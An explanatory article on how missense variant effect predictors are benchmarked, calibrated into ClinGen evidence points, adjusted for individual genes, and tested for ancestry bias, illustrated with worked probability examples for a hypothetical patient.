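Some sites in the genome mutate much more often than others, and AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Prediction Tools May Misjudge Mutation Risks, Study Finds* (2026) describes work by the Weghorn research group showing that these differences skew predictors' scores. Genomes appear to be more robust against their most common mutations, but this effect was too small to explain the skew. Using real siblings as controls also helps with this problem, because patients and siblings have largely the same mutation-prone sites and the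 skew should affect both counts. Researchers who instead compare patients with a theoretical expected count need an accurate map of mutation rates.

A predictor that scores variants only by which gene they are in can still do well in this test. Researchers discovered many developmental disorder genes because patients had more de novo variants in them than expected. If a predictor gave a high score to every variant in those genes, it would flag far more variants in patients than in siblings, even in families whose data were not used to build it. Comparing variants within the same genes would help, but healthy siblings have very few de novo variants in those genes.

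The test also leaves out inherited variants and therefore most recessive disorders, which are particularly important in communities where marriage between relatives is common. For ancestry groups with few sequenced families, the results are too uncertain to be useful. With 1,000 patients and 1,000 siblings, the 95% confidence interval for predictor A's excess of 180 runs from about 140 to 220. With 50 of each and the same rates, predictor A would flag 15 variants in patients and 6 in siblings. The interval for that excess of 9 runs from about 0 to 18, so the true excess could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate.

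### Where the rankings agree

| Test | Highest-ranked predictors |
|---|---|
| Assays of 36 proteins (Livesey and Marsh) | CPT-1, AlphaMissense, ESCOTT |
| Traits in UK Biobank (Tabet and colleagues) | AlphaMissense, VARITY, ESM-1v |
| Traits in All of Us (Tabet and colleagues) | AlphaMissense, REVEL |
| Newly classified variants (Rastogi and colleagues) | ClinPred, MetaRNN |
| The same test, balanced within genes and without predictors that use allele frequency | AlphaMissense, an ESM model, EVE |

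AlphaMissense is at or near the top of every ranking except the one based on all newly classified variants, where gene-level circularity and allele frequency can both inflate the results. Livesey and Marsh looked at the predictors included in both studies and found a correlation of 0.93 between the share of assay comparisons a predictor won and the number of biobank traits for which it was best or tied. The assays and biobanks measure things as different as yeast growth and human cholesterol, so a flaw in one type of measurement is unlikely to explain this agreement.

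The tests could still share a weakness. Brandes notes that most predictors do worse on variants that increase or change a protein's function than on those that reduce it. Many assays detect mainly lost function, and studies that link genes to traits usually pool variants, assuming they act in the same direction. A predictor could therefore do well on both kinds of test and still miss a variant that makes a protein overactive, which is how some dominant disorders arise.

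A high rank also doesn't show what a particular score means. The assay and biobank results, like the AUC, would not change if a predictor scored every variant too high. Before Hodan's laboratory can use her variant's score as evidence, someone has to work out how likely a variant with that score is to be harmful.

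## How does a predictor's score become clinical evidence?

*Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pathogenic and benign variants get each score from 13 missense predictors, including REVEL. It used these measurements to set ClinGen's cut-offs for supporting, moderate and strong evidence under PP3 and BP4, the codes for computational evidence that a variant is harmful or harmless. A REVEL score of 0.80, for example, now counts as moderate evidence of harm. But the cut-offs are averages over almost 2,000 genes, and many genes differ greatly from the average.

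The 2015 criteria allowed computational evidence to count only as supporting, worth 1 point, and only if all the predictors that a laboratory ran agreed. They set no cut-offs, so laboratories often used the ones that developers recommended, which were much too lenient. CADD's recommended cut-off for a harmful variant was 20, yet benign variants were about six times as likely as pathogenic ones to score close to 20. About 65% of rare missense variants from gnomAD fell on the harmful side of that cut-off, although Pejaver and colleagues estimate that only 4.4% of them are pathogenic. At the developers' cut-offs, agreement among the popular predictors CADD, SIFT and PolyPhen-2, in any combination, did not amount to even supporting evidence.

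### From a score to a probability

The calculation starts with a prior probability, the chance that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at its score. Pejaver and colleagues estimated it from 363,894 rare missense variants in gnomAD, all in genes with at least one known pathogenic variant. They didn't use the share of pathogenic variants in ClinVar, because laboratories don't submit a random sample of the variants that people carry. Their algorithm repeatedly picked a pathogenic variant from ClinVar and removed the gnomAD variant most similar to it. The matches were close at first but became much worse after 4.41% of the gnomAD variants had been removed, because few of those left resembled pathogenic ones. Pejaver and colleagues therefore used that percentage as the prior.

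The next step is to find out how much a score should change this probability. The likelihood ratio for a score s is:

likelihood ratio = (share of pathogenic variants scoring near s) / (share of benign variants scoring near s)

The team calculated it from 11,834 ClinVar variants, leaving out uncertain and conflicting classifications and any variant known to be in a predictor's training data. For each score, they looked at a narrow window around it that contained at least 100 labelled variants. The likelihood ratio then updates the prior:

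posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't.

Suppose a test set has 4,000 pathogenic and 8,000 benign variants, and 80 pathogenic and 20 benign ones score near 0.8. The likelihood ratio for that score is (80/4,000) / (20/8,000) = 8. If the prior probability of pathogenicity is 4.41%, the prior odds are 0.0441/0.9559 = 0.0461. The posterior odds are then 8 × 0.0461 = 0.37, so a variant with this score has a 27% chance of being pathogenic. The proportion among test variants with this score is higher, at 80%, because a third of the test set is pathogenic.

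Finally, Pejaver and colleagues decided how large the likelihood ratio must be for each strength of evidence. They chose values that let the usual combinations of evidence reach 90% for "likely pathogenic" and 99% for "pathogenic". Supporting evidence needs a ratio of at least 2.406, moderate 5.79, strong 33.5 and very strong 1,124. Each value is the square of the one before, so every point multiplies the odds by about 2.4:

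likelihood ratio = 2.406^points

This is why laboratories can add points instead of multiplying ratios.

The cut-offs are deliberately cautious. The team recalculated each ratio on 10,000 random resamples of the data and required the lower end of the resulting range to meet the standard at the cut-off and at every higher score.

### The cut-offs

*Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method and data to AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY_R, which brought the number of calibrated predictors to 16. It also added cut-offs for evidence worth 3 points, to prepare for a revised version of the criteria.

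| Points | REVEL | AlphaMissense | VARITY_R | ESM1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (strong, harmful) | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more | 0.965 or more | −24.0 or less |
| +3 | 0.879 to 0.931 | 0.972 to 0.989 | 0.915 to 0.964 | −23.9 to −14.0 |
| +2 (moderate) | 0.773 to 0.878 | 0.906 to 0.971 | 0.842 to 0.914 | −13.9 to −12.2 |
| +1 (supporting) | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 | 0.675 to 0.841 | −12.1 to −10.7 |
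| 0 (no evidence) | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 | 0.252 to 0.674 | −10.6 to −6.4 |
| −1 (supporting, harmless) | 0.184 to 0.290 | 0.100 to 0.169 | 0.117 to 0.251 | −6.3 to −3.2 |
| −2 (moderate) | 0.053 to 0.183 | 0.071 to 0.099 | 0.064 to 0.116 | −3.1 to 8.7 |
| −3 | 0.017 to 0.052 | 0.070 or less | 0.037 to 0.063 | 8.8 or more |
| −4 (strong) | 0.016 or less | not reached | 0.036 or less | not reached |

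Unlike the other predictors' scores, ESM1b's published scores are more negative for more harmful changes. The current criteria have no 3-point level, so a laboratory using them counts any REVEL score from 0.773 to 0.931 as moderate evidence.

How strongly a score counts as evidence depends on the predictor. A score of 0.85 is moderate evidence from REVEL but only supporting evidence from AlphaMissense. AlphaMissense's developers call a variant likely pathogenic if it scores above 0.564, but that threshold is in the range where a score provides no clinical evidence. Bergquist and colleagues found that the newer predictors were at best a modest improvement on the older ones. They also tried to calibrate EVE, but didn't recommend its cut-offs because it had no score for about half of the benign variants.

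ClinGen advises laboratories to choose one predictor before seeing any scores. A laboratory that ran all seven recommended predictors and reported only the one giving the strongest evidence of disease would overstate that evidence, because the cut-offs are valid only when the predictor wasn't chosen for its high score.

When tested on 9,114 variants that were new to ClinVar in 2020, the 2022 cut-offs gave likelihood ratios that met or exceeded the requirement at nearly every level. The conservation score PhyloP narrowly missed it at one level. Some of the older predictors also fell short at the new 3-point level. Like the original calibration, this check assumes that laboratories made little use of predictors when classifying the variants.

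### Hodan's variant, with two different priors

Suppose Hodan's missense variant has a REVEL score of 0.80. Under the original 2015 rules it could earn at most 1 point, but it now earns 2. Using the minimum likelihood ratio for moderate evidence:

- prior odds: 0.0441/0.9559 = 0.0461
- posterior odds: 5.79 × 0.0461 = 0.267
- posterior probability: 0.267/1.267 = 21%

A predictor score rated "moderate evidence of harm" still leaves a 79% chance that the variant is harmless, so other evidence is needed. The score contributes 2 points. The variant's absence from gnomAD adds 1 point, and its absence from both parents adds 4. The total of 7 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 467 and a 96% probability that the variant is harmful. Without a sample from the patient's father, the total would be 3 points and the probability 39%.

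If the variant were in a gene where harmful missense variants are much rarer, with a prior of 1%, the prior odds would be 0.0101, and the same score would give a probability of only 5.5%.

| Prior | After the REVEL score alone | After all 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 83% |
| 4.41% | 21% | 96% |
| 10% | 39% | 98% |

At the 1% prior, the variant would still have enough points to be called likely pathogenic, but its probability of being pathogenic would be below the 90% that the term is supposed to mean. Moderate evidence would need a likelihood ratio of nearly 10 to restore that meaning, and Hodan's score would then count only as supporting evidence.

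*Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) gives about 1% as a realistic prior for protein-coding genes as a whole. This is one reason ClinGen restricts PP3 and BP4 to genes in which missense variants are known to cause disease. Using the same cut-offs to search for new disease genes would give many scores too much weight.

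The 10% prior comes from clinical experience, and an earlier Bayesian version of the criteria used it. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (slides by Laner, 2026) gives that version's likelihood ratios as 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.33 for moderate, 18.7 for strong and 350 for very strong. Some developers still calibrate with these values, as in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, so their threshold for "moderate" evidence is lower than ClinGen's.

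Some laboratories worried that the 2022 cut-offs would label too many variants as having strong evidence of harm. Stenton and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the calibration, checked this in 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The median person had about 75 rare missense variants in disease genes. One of these reached strong evidence of harm, three to five reached moderate, and more than half had evidence of being harmless. That number of strong scores is manageable, but it means that most patients have one whether or not it explains their disease, often in a recessive gene where a single faulty copy does no harm. A strong score alone gives a variant 4 points, which leaves it a VUS.

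### Genes that don't fit the average

The 4.41% prior and the cut-offs both come from pooling variants across genes. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (Tejura et al., 2024, *American Journal of Human Genetics*) tested whether the cut-offs for REVEL and BayesDel hold within individual genes. It counted the known pathogenic and benign variants in each score interval for 3,668 disease genes.

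Only about 10% of the score intervals had enough variants to evaluate. In about 70% of those, labelled "trending discordant", the predictor made more mistakes than the ClinGen calibration implies. About 22% of the missense variants of uncertain significance in the analysed genes had scores in these intervals, so laboratories may be assigning the wrong strength of evidence to many of them.

General cut-offs can overstate the evidence when scores in a gene are distributed differently from scores across the genome. Suppose a gene has 50 known pathogenic and 50 known benign variants, and most of both score high because evolution has conserved nearly the whole protein. If 20 of the pathogenic variants and 10 of the benign ones are in REVEL's moderate interval, the likelihood ratio for that interval is 2. That is too low even for supporting evidence, but a laboratory following the general cut-offs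 would add 2 points for moderate evidence.

The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to all disease genes, because the intervals that could be evaluated are in genes with many labelled variants, and these genes may not be typical. For the other 90% of intervals, nobody knows whether the cut-offs are right.

Few genes have enough labelled variants, both pathogenic and benign, for the obvious remedy of giving each gene its own cut-offs. ClinGen's original method needs at least 100 labelled variants in each window of scores, which is more than most genes have in total. Benign variants are often scarcer, as in *PTEN*.

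Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, found ways to calibrate predictors for individual genes with less data. They first estimated a separate prior for each of 648 genes. The median was 5%, close to ClinGen's figure, but the priors ranged from almost zero to 32.2%. They then tried 11 methods of fitting a curve to each gene's labelled variants and used simulations to find which method worked best for a given amount of data. They accepted a calibration if its average error was no more than 1 point. This produced gene-specific cut-offs for 132 genes, about 3% of those with good evidence of a link to disease.

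Gene-specific cut-offs can greatly improve the evidence. In *MSH2*, a cancer gene, 53% of the labelled variants received evidence in the right direction with the general REVEL cut-offs, compared with 93% with gene-specific ones. Across the 101 genes that Chen and colleagues calibrated for REVEL, the gene-specific cut-offs matched the required likelihood ratios better than the general ones in 65 genes and equally well in 10. The advantage for AlphaMissense was smaller and not statistically significant. The calibrations and these comparisons both use ClinVar labels, so errors in the labels would affect both.

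For another 2,637 genes, the team pooled variants from protein domains (distinct structural parts of a protein) with similar distributions of predictor scores. This grouping doesn't require labels because the predictor can score every possible variant. But the grouping is valid only if domains with similar scores also have similar patterns of harmful and harmless variants. This condition is hardest to check in the genes with the fewest labels, which are also the genes that most need pooling.

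Variants can also be grouped by the inheritance pattern of their gene or the conservation of their region. *The Impact of Clinical and Molecular Variant Properties on Calibration and Performance* tested 25 predictors and found that most were more accurate for variants in recessive and X-linked genes than for those in dominant genes. After recalibration, the cut-offs were lower in poorly conserved regions than in highly conserved ones. The general cut-offs also do not account for ancestry, although *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* has applied them to separate ancestry groups.

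Expert panels can already set their own rules for individual genes. *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* describes how the panel for *TP53*, a gene behind an inherited cancer syndrome, tested ClinGen's BayesDel cut-offs on two sets of variants. One set had clinical or laboratory classifications, and the other came from a large functional assay. The strengths of evidence didn't match those ClinGen had assigned, so the panel explored other ranges. ClinGen tells laboratories to use the general cut-offs unless gene-specific guidance exists, so if Hodan's gene has no panel, her laboratory has little choice but to use them.

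### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding points is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among pathogenic variants and, separately, among benign ones. Within each group, one piece of evidence shouldn't help to predict another.

Allele frequency can easily break this rule. If a predictor only checked whether a variant was missing from gnomAD, Hodan's variant would get 1 point under PM2, the code for rarity, and another under PP3 for the same fact. The likelihood ratio would rise from 2.4 to 5.8, and the probability from 10% to 21%, without any new information. Real predictors that use frequency combine it with other clues, so the overlap is smaller, but Bulloni and colleagues found that a quarter of the predictors they reviewed use it.

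To avoid double counting, ClinGen calibrates only predictors that don't rely heavily on allele frequency, such as REVEL and a version of BayesDel that omits it. This rule excludes ClinPred and MetaRNN, the top performers in the CAGI test. Laboratories can then add the points for rarity without a limit. AlphaMissense is a borderline case. It doesn't look up a variant's frequency, but its training used frequency data, so some double counting may remain.

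Conservation is harder to avoid counting twice, because most predictors use it and it also tends to be high in the parts of a protein that matter most. Laboratories can give 2 points under another code, PM1, when a variant lies in one of these critical regions or in a cluster of known disease variants. Together with 4 points for a strong predictor score under PP3, that would make 6, enough for "likely pathogenic" without any observation of the patient or the family. Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend limiting PP3 and PM1 to a combined 4 points.

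The limit is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has measured how much the two codes overlap. It also doesn't cover PS1 and PM5, which give points when other variants at the same position are known to be pathogenic. Pejaver and colleagues list these codes as overlapping with predictors too. The *TP53* panel limits PS1 and PM5 to 4 points combined, but that addresses their overlap with each other, not with predictors.

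### The current rules and the draft revision

Laboratories still classify variants under the 2015 criteria, updated with ClinGen's 2022 and 2025 cut-offs. The planned replacement, version 4.0, is a draft, and ClinGen labels the draft's online calculator as not intended for clinical use. The third round of pilot testing began on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026).

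One stated goal of the revision is to avoid double counting. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft format for recording classifications, divides evidence into three branches: observations of people, the specificity of the gene or region, and functional and predictive data. Each branch has a maximum number of points, so a predictor and a laboratory assay share one limit because both belong to the third branch.

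ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, notes by the developers of a variant classification program, describes an earlier draft that went further on rarity and gave no points for absence from gnomAD. If the final version does the same and leaves the points for Hodan's other evidence unchanged, her total would drop from 7 to 6, still just enough for "likely pathogenic".

The revision could have a larger effect on variants that look harmless. The 2015 rules require at least two pieces of supporting evidence to call a variant likely benign. The draft requires only a total of −1, so a REVEL score of 0.25 could be enough by itself. More than half of the rare missense variants in Stenton and colleagues' patients had at least that much computational evidence of being harmless.

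The pilot by Biesecker and colleagues included a missense variant with only predictive data and a total of −1. All 26 classifications were "likely benign", as the draft intends, but 42% of the curators disagreed with that result. Their caution seems justified for genes in which harmful variants make a protein overactive, since predictors tend to miss such variants. A laboratory that called one likely benign because of its score would have less reason to test the parents or reexamine the variant.

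## Do variant effect predictors work equally well across ancestries?

ClinGen's cut-offs are averages over ancestry groups as well as over genes, so they suit everyone only if predictors work equally well in every group. The leading predictors probably rank known variants about equally well across groups. But researchers disagree about how to test this, and the tests so far mostly leave out newly discovered variants such as Hodan's.

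### How ancestry could affect a score

A predictor such as REVEL gives a variant the same score regardless of who carries it. It can still be less accurate for one ancestry group than another, because the groups tend to carry different rare variants. If a predictor gives overly high scores to variants found mainly in East Africa, people of East African descent will get more false alarms.

Training data could cause such errors. HGMD has listed as disease-causing some harmless variants that are common in people of African ancestry, and a predictor trained on those labels might score similar variants too high. Bulloni and colleagues point out that predictors trained only on evolutionary or sequence data are not directly exposed to this problem. AlphaMissense wasn't trained on clinical labels either, but if a harmless variant is common in Somalia and missing from the databases, its training may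 have treated that variant as harmful.

In *Pervasive ancestry bias in variant effect predictors* (2024), Pathak, Bora and colleagues tested predictors for ancestry bias. According to Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (2026), Pathak's team found that scores were distributed differently across ancestry groups for some predictors, those trained or evaluated on databases such as ClinVar and HGMD. The differences were smaller for predictors that used no information about human populations. Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues report in *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (2025) that AlphaMissense, BayesDel and REVEL showed significant bias towards European populations in the Pathak analysis.

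### Different scores can be correct

A difference in scores between groups is not necessarily an error. If group A had twice as many harmful variants per 1,000 rare variants as group B, an accurate predictor would score a larger share of group A's rare variants as harmful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare variants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmful | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged by predictor 1 | 40, all correctly | 20, all correctly |
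| Flagged by predictor 2 | 40, all correctly | 40, of which 20 correctly |

Predictor 1 is perfect, but its scores differ between the groups. Predictor 2 flags the same share of variants in each group, but half of its flags in group B are wrong.

Real ancestry groups probably differ in a similar way. Hoffing and colleagues counted rare missense variants in 4,780 disease genes in UK Biobank participants. They defined a variant as rare if its frequency was below 1% in every gnomAD group.

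| Ancestry group | Participants | Rare missense variants per person |
|---|---|---|
| African | 6,334 | 161 |
| Central and South Asian | 8,542 | 125 |
| East Asian | 2,637 | 119 |
| Middle Eastern | 1,514 | 113 |
| European | 406,951 | 94 |
| Admixed American | 963 | 90 |

The rare variants of people of African ancestry were, on average, at less conserved positions than those of other ancestry groups. Changes at less conserved positions are more likely to be harmless, so an accurate predictor should give these variants lower scores on average.

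The contrast between types of predictor is harder to explain by biology alone. All of them scored variants from the same populations, so a purely biological difference should appear in every type. The differences are larger in predictors that use clinical or population data, which suggests that those data add either bias or real information that the other predictors lack. To tell which, researchers need to compare the scores with known variant effects.

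### A test on 50 African and 50 European men

In *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines*, Zhou, Gheybi and colleagues (2025) compared 54 predictors across ancestries. They used the genomes of 50 Black South African men and 50 men of European ancestry, 49 of whom were Australian. All 100 men had prostate cancer, and nearly all cases were advanced.

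The team took its labels from ClinVar and from InterVar, a program that automatically applies 18 of the ACMG/AMP criteria. The team then measured each predictor's sensitivity.

| Source of labels | Pathogenic variants, African | Pathogenic variants, European | Mean sensitivity, African | Mean sensitivity, European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar | 39 | 99 | 77% | 74% |
| InterVar | 135 | 146 | 66% | 71% |
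| Both combined | 158 | 202 | 68% | 70% |

The abstract reports the InterVar result, 66% versus 71%, as the overall finding. With ClinVar labels, mean sensitivity was slightly higher for the African men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The InterVar gap could come from wrong labels. InterVar counts absence from population databases as evidence of harm, so it may have labelled some harmless African variants as pathogenic because those databases include few Africans. A predictor that correctly scored these as harmless would appear to miss them. An average predictor flagged about 89 of the 135 African variants. If 10 of the 46 it didn't flag were harmless, its true sensitivity would be 89/125, or 71%, the same as for the European men. InterVar's criteria also include computational predictions, so some of the predictors may have helped produce the labels.

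The p-value of about 0.00001 also makes the gap look more certain than it is. It appears to come from comparing 54 pairs of results as if each predictor were independent evidence, but the predictors all scored the same small sets of variants, and many share inputs. For a single predictor with a sensitivity of 66% on 135 variants in the African set and 71% on 146 in the European set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points higher in the African set to 16 points higher in the European set.

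A low sensitivity might be acceptable if a predictor also raised fewer false alarms. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error in one number and is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for guessing. With InterVar labels, it averaged 0.23 for the African men and 0.20 for the European men. However, the coefficient also depends on the mix of variants, and pathogenic variants made up 0.4% of the African set and less than 0.2% of the European one, so the higher average doesn't show that the predictors worked better for Africans.

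Zhou and colleagues recommend partly different predictors for African and European data. They name MutationTaster, DANN, LRT and GERP-RS as top performers only for African data, and REVEL as one of four top performers only for European data. It is too early for laboratories to follow this advice, because some of 54 predictors ranked on so few variants will come near the top by luck, and the team had no second group of patients in which to check the ranking. The study also used the predictors' default or recommended cut-offs, so a laboratory that uses ClinGen's could see a larger gap between the groups or none.

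### Comparing equally rare variants

Hoffing and colleagues tested the predictors on labelled variants from ClinVar and HGMD, and measured accuracy with AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. They assigned each variant to every ancestry group in which gnomAD had recorded it, and removed the variants used to train REVEL, MutPred2 and BayesDel. The counts of variants per person came from 425,978 UK Biobank participants, a total that excludes the 963 Admixed Americans.

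The main test compared the European group with each of the five others for REVEL, MutPred2 and AlphaMissense. With all variants pooled, nearly all 15 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. When the team compared only variants of similar frequency, 5 of 42 comparisons did.

The pooled gap arose mainly because the predictors were much more accurate on the rarest variants. gnomAD contains far more Europeans than people of any other ancestry, so it has recorded many more of the extremely rare variants that Europeans carry. This made the European test set easier, much as the African photographs in the facial analysis study showed disorders that were easier to recognise.

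This is the best evidence that the leading predictors don't strongly favour Europeans, but it doesn't establish that they are equally accurate across ancestries. The five remaining differences were significant even after correction for multiple testing, and chance alone would produce only about 0.1 such differences in 42 comparisons. The comparisons overlap, so one unusual set of European variants could have produced several of the differences. Hoffing and colleagues call the differences small and say they need further investigation, but conclude that laboratories can use the predictors for patients of any ancestry.

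A non-significant result may also mean only that a group had too few variants to detect a difference. The smaller ancestry groups have fewer labelled variants, and dividing those variants by frequency leaves even fewer in each comparison.

Counting the same variant in several groups makes any gap between them look smaller. Suppose 80% of the African group's harmful variants also occur in Europeans. A predictor flags 90% of these shared variants and 90% of the harmful variants found only in Europeans, but 70% of those found only in Africans. Its sensitivity is then 90% for the European group and 86% for the African group, so a 20-point gap on the unshared variants becomes a 4-point gap overall. The 4-point gap is a fair summary for patients whose variants resemble those in the test, but the 20-point gap applies to a patient whose variant is found only in Africans.

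The test also excluded every variant missing from gnomAD. Hodan's variant is missing from it, as are many that cause severe childhood disorders, because they are new mutations or occur in a single family.

Frequencies are also less reliable for the smaller groups. If gnomAD had 1,000 people from one group, a variant seen once would have a frequency of 1/2,000, or 0.05%. In a group of 500,000, it would be 0.0001%. Two variants with the same true frequency could therefore end up in different frequency bins. Hoffing and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct for this.

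Researchers on both sides have worked on the methods they favour. Predrag Radivojac, the last author of the Hoffing study, helped develop REVEL, MutPred2 and ClinGen's cut-offs. Livesey and Marsh, who found that population-free predictors did well on laboratory assays, co-authored the Pathak study.

### Correcting for which variants have labels

Laboratories don't classify a random sample of variants, which can create an apparent gap in predictor performance between ancestry groups even if every label is correct. In an invented example, a predictor flags 95% of harmful variants in well-studied genes and 75% of those in other genes. In both ancestry groups, half of all harmful variants are in well-studied genes.

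| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled harmful variants in well-studied genes | 90% | 60% |
| Sensitivity measured on labelled variants | 93% | 87% |
| True sensitivity | 85% | 85% |

The predictor is equally sensitive in both groups, but its sensitivity measured on labelled variants differs by 6 points between them. The simplest correction is to give less weight to labelled variants in well-studied genes, so that those genes count for the same share as they do among all variants. Measured sensitivity then falls to 85% in both groups.

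In real data, labelled and unlabelled variants differ in more complicated ways than which of two kinds of gene they come from. *Are your fairness metrics accurate?* (De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that combines labelled and unlabelled variants to estimate fairness more accurately when the labels come from a biased sample. It works without the ancestry of the labelled variants, but it requires the list of numbers the predictor uses to represent each variant, so that it can compare labelled and unlabelled variants in detail.

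Few predictors provide these numbers, and Hoffing and colleagues say the procedure works for only two of the seven recommended for clinical use. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues applied it to one predictor trained on population data and found only minor differences between broad ancestry groups. This supports the Hoffing result by a different method, but only for that predictor. The procedure is designed to correct for bias in which variants have labels, so it may miss bias caused by wrong labels.

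### popEVE and the claim of no ancestry bias

popEVE, from researchers at Harvard Medical School and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, uses human population data in a way that should limit ancestry bias. Its purpose is to make scores comparable between genes. EVE and ESM-1v can tell which changes are most likely to damage a particular protein, but damage to one protein may kill a child while damage to another has mild effects late in life.

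For every possible amino acid change in a protein, popEVE's developers recorded whether anyone in UK Biobank carries it. They then fitted a smooth curve, f, that predicts this from the change's evolutionary score, s:

probability that someone carries the change = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(s)))

popEVE calculates the new score, f(s), separately from EVE and ESM-1v and averages the two values. Suppose two genes each have many possible changes with the same evolutionary score, and participants carry 20% of these changes in gene A but 2% in gene B. The new score is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.4 in gene A and ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.9 in gene B. Lower scores mean more harm, so popEVE treats the changes in gene B as more harmful. Its threshold for a severe variant is −5.056, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% that any participant carries the change.

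*Deep generative modeling of the human proteome* (Orenbuch, Kollasch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes two features of popEVE meant to limit the effect of ancestry. First, popEVE uses only whether a variant is present, so a variant carried by one participant counts the same as one carried by thousands. Second, the curve depends only on the evolutionary score, so popEVE cannot raise or lower one variant's score on its own. If UK Biobank lacks a harmless Somali variant, that is one missing observation among the thousands of possible changes in the gene (9,500 for a protein of 500 amino acids).

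Bias could still affect a whole gene. If a gene tolerates many changes that are found mainly outside Europe, a curve fitted to mostly European participants would make the gene look too sensitive to change. popEVE would then rate the gene's variants as too harmful in every patient, but false alarms would be more common among patients from the populations that carry the tolerated variants.

popEVE's developers checked for ancestry bias by comparing the scores of rare variants across gnomAD populations, and found similar distributions. They did not report how often popEVE was right in each population. Rare variants differ in conservation between these populations, so similar distributions don't by themselves show that the scores are equally accurate. The developers cite the Pathak study as independent support, but its finding was also about score distributions.

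Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* goes further, claiming that popEVE did not perform worse in people from under-represented backgrounds. Supporting that claim requires a measure of performance for each group, which the developers didn't publish. In BIST's *AI learns from the tree of life to support rare disease diagnosis*, Jonathan Frazer, who helped to lead the work, similarly says that people shouldn't get a frightening result because databases under-represent their community. He says popEVE helps to correct this, which is plausible given its design.

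The Broad Institute article also states that popEVE was tested on about 30,000 undiagnosed patients and led to "a diagnosis in about one-third of cases". This doesn't match the published results. Some of the 31,058 patients in the study already had a known diagnosis. popEVE found a new, severe missense mutation in 4.5% of patients, and neither the main text nor the methods give a diagnosis rate of one-third. A flagged variant is only a candidate until a laboratory has reviewed it.

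popEVE scored a new mutation as severe in 4.5% of patients but only 0.2% of unaffected siblings. By the excess calculation used for de novo variants, (4.5 − 0.2)/4.5, about 96% of the flagged patients may have a mutation that contributes to their disorder. Part of this success probably comes from identifying which genes matter, since the population data mainly change the ranking between genes.

popEVE also flagged fewer healthy people than AlphaMissense did. At a threshold that caught half of the diagnosed patients, 11% of UK Biobank participants had an equally severe variant according to popEVE, compared with 44% for AlphaMissense. But most participants have European ancestry, so this doesn't show how many false alarms either predictor would raise for Somali patients.

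popEVE might be particularly useful if Hodan's father couldn't give a sample. Among 513 patients with a severe de novo missense variant, popEVE ranked that variant as the most harmful 98% of the time, without using the parents' DNA. Patients of African ancestry have more rare missense variants that could outrank the real cause, and the developers did not report this result by ancestry.

### A patient's other variants

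All of these tests assume that a variant has one correct score. Most predictors insert the variant into the reference genome, but a patient's DNA differs from the reference at 4 to 5 million places. *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* (Schilder, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) examined how much these differences could change a prediction.

The pVEP framework inserts a clinical variant into a real person's protein or DNA sequence. An existing AI model scores the sequence with and without the variant, and the difference is the variant's predicted effect in that person. The study used 3,819 genomes from around the world and about 85,000 clinical variants. People of African ancestry had the most diverse proteins. Of all the distinct protein sequences, 27% occurred only in that group, compared with 11% that occurred only in Europeans.

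A variant's predicted effect often depended on the rest of the protein sequence. Among missense variants tested in at least 20 versions of a protein, more than 95% had scores that clustered around two or more values. One variant in *VHL*, a gene behind an inherited cancer syndrome, was predicted to be harmless in the reference sequence but very harmful in a version of the protein found in people of African ancestry. ClinVar lists the variant as pathogenic, so the usual method of scoring variants in the reference sequence would have missed it.

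A *BRCA1* variant showed the opposite effect. SpliceAI predicted that it would create a false splice site in nearly everyone, but not in two sequences found in South Asians, which have another change that removes the false site. The "pathogenic" variant might therefore do much less damage in a person with both changes.

These are changes in predictions, and nobody has confirmed them in patients. Schilder and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the variation is biological and how much comes from errors in the models. No large experiment has tested the same variants in many genetic backgrounds. For splicing, the team compared SpliceAI's predictions with an experiment on about 30,000 versions of part of *BRCA2*, and the predictions partly reproduced the measured effects of pairs of changes. That makes the *BRCA1* example more believable, but it doesn't support the *VHL* example, which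 came from a protein language model.

If some of these effects are real, the usual tests of ancestry bias would miss them. ClinVar gives each variant one label, which evaluators apply to everyone who carries it. A predictor could match that label and still be wrong for patients whose other variants make this one more or less harmful.

### What would make a predictor fair?

Whether predictors are fair depends partly on which outcome ought to be equal. The results so far satisfy some definitions and not others.

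| What should be equal across groups | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The number of variants per person with strong evidence of harm | Nearly equal, at 1.6 to 1.8 |
| The number of variants per person with no usable evidence | Unequal, at 22.3 to 34.9 |
| AUC | Mostly similar for known variants of similar frequency |
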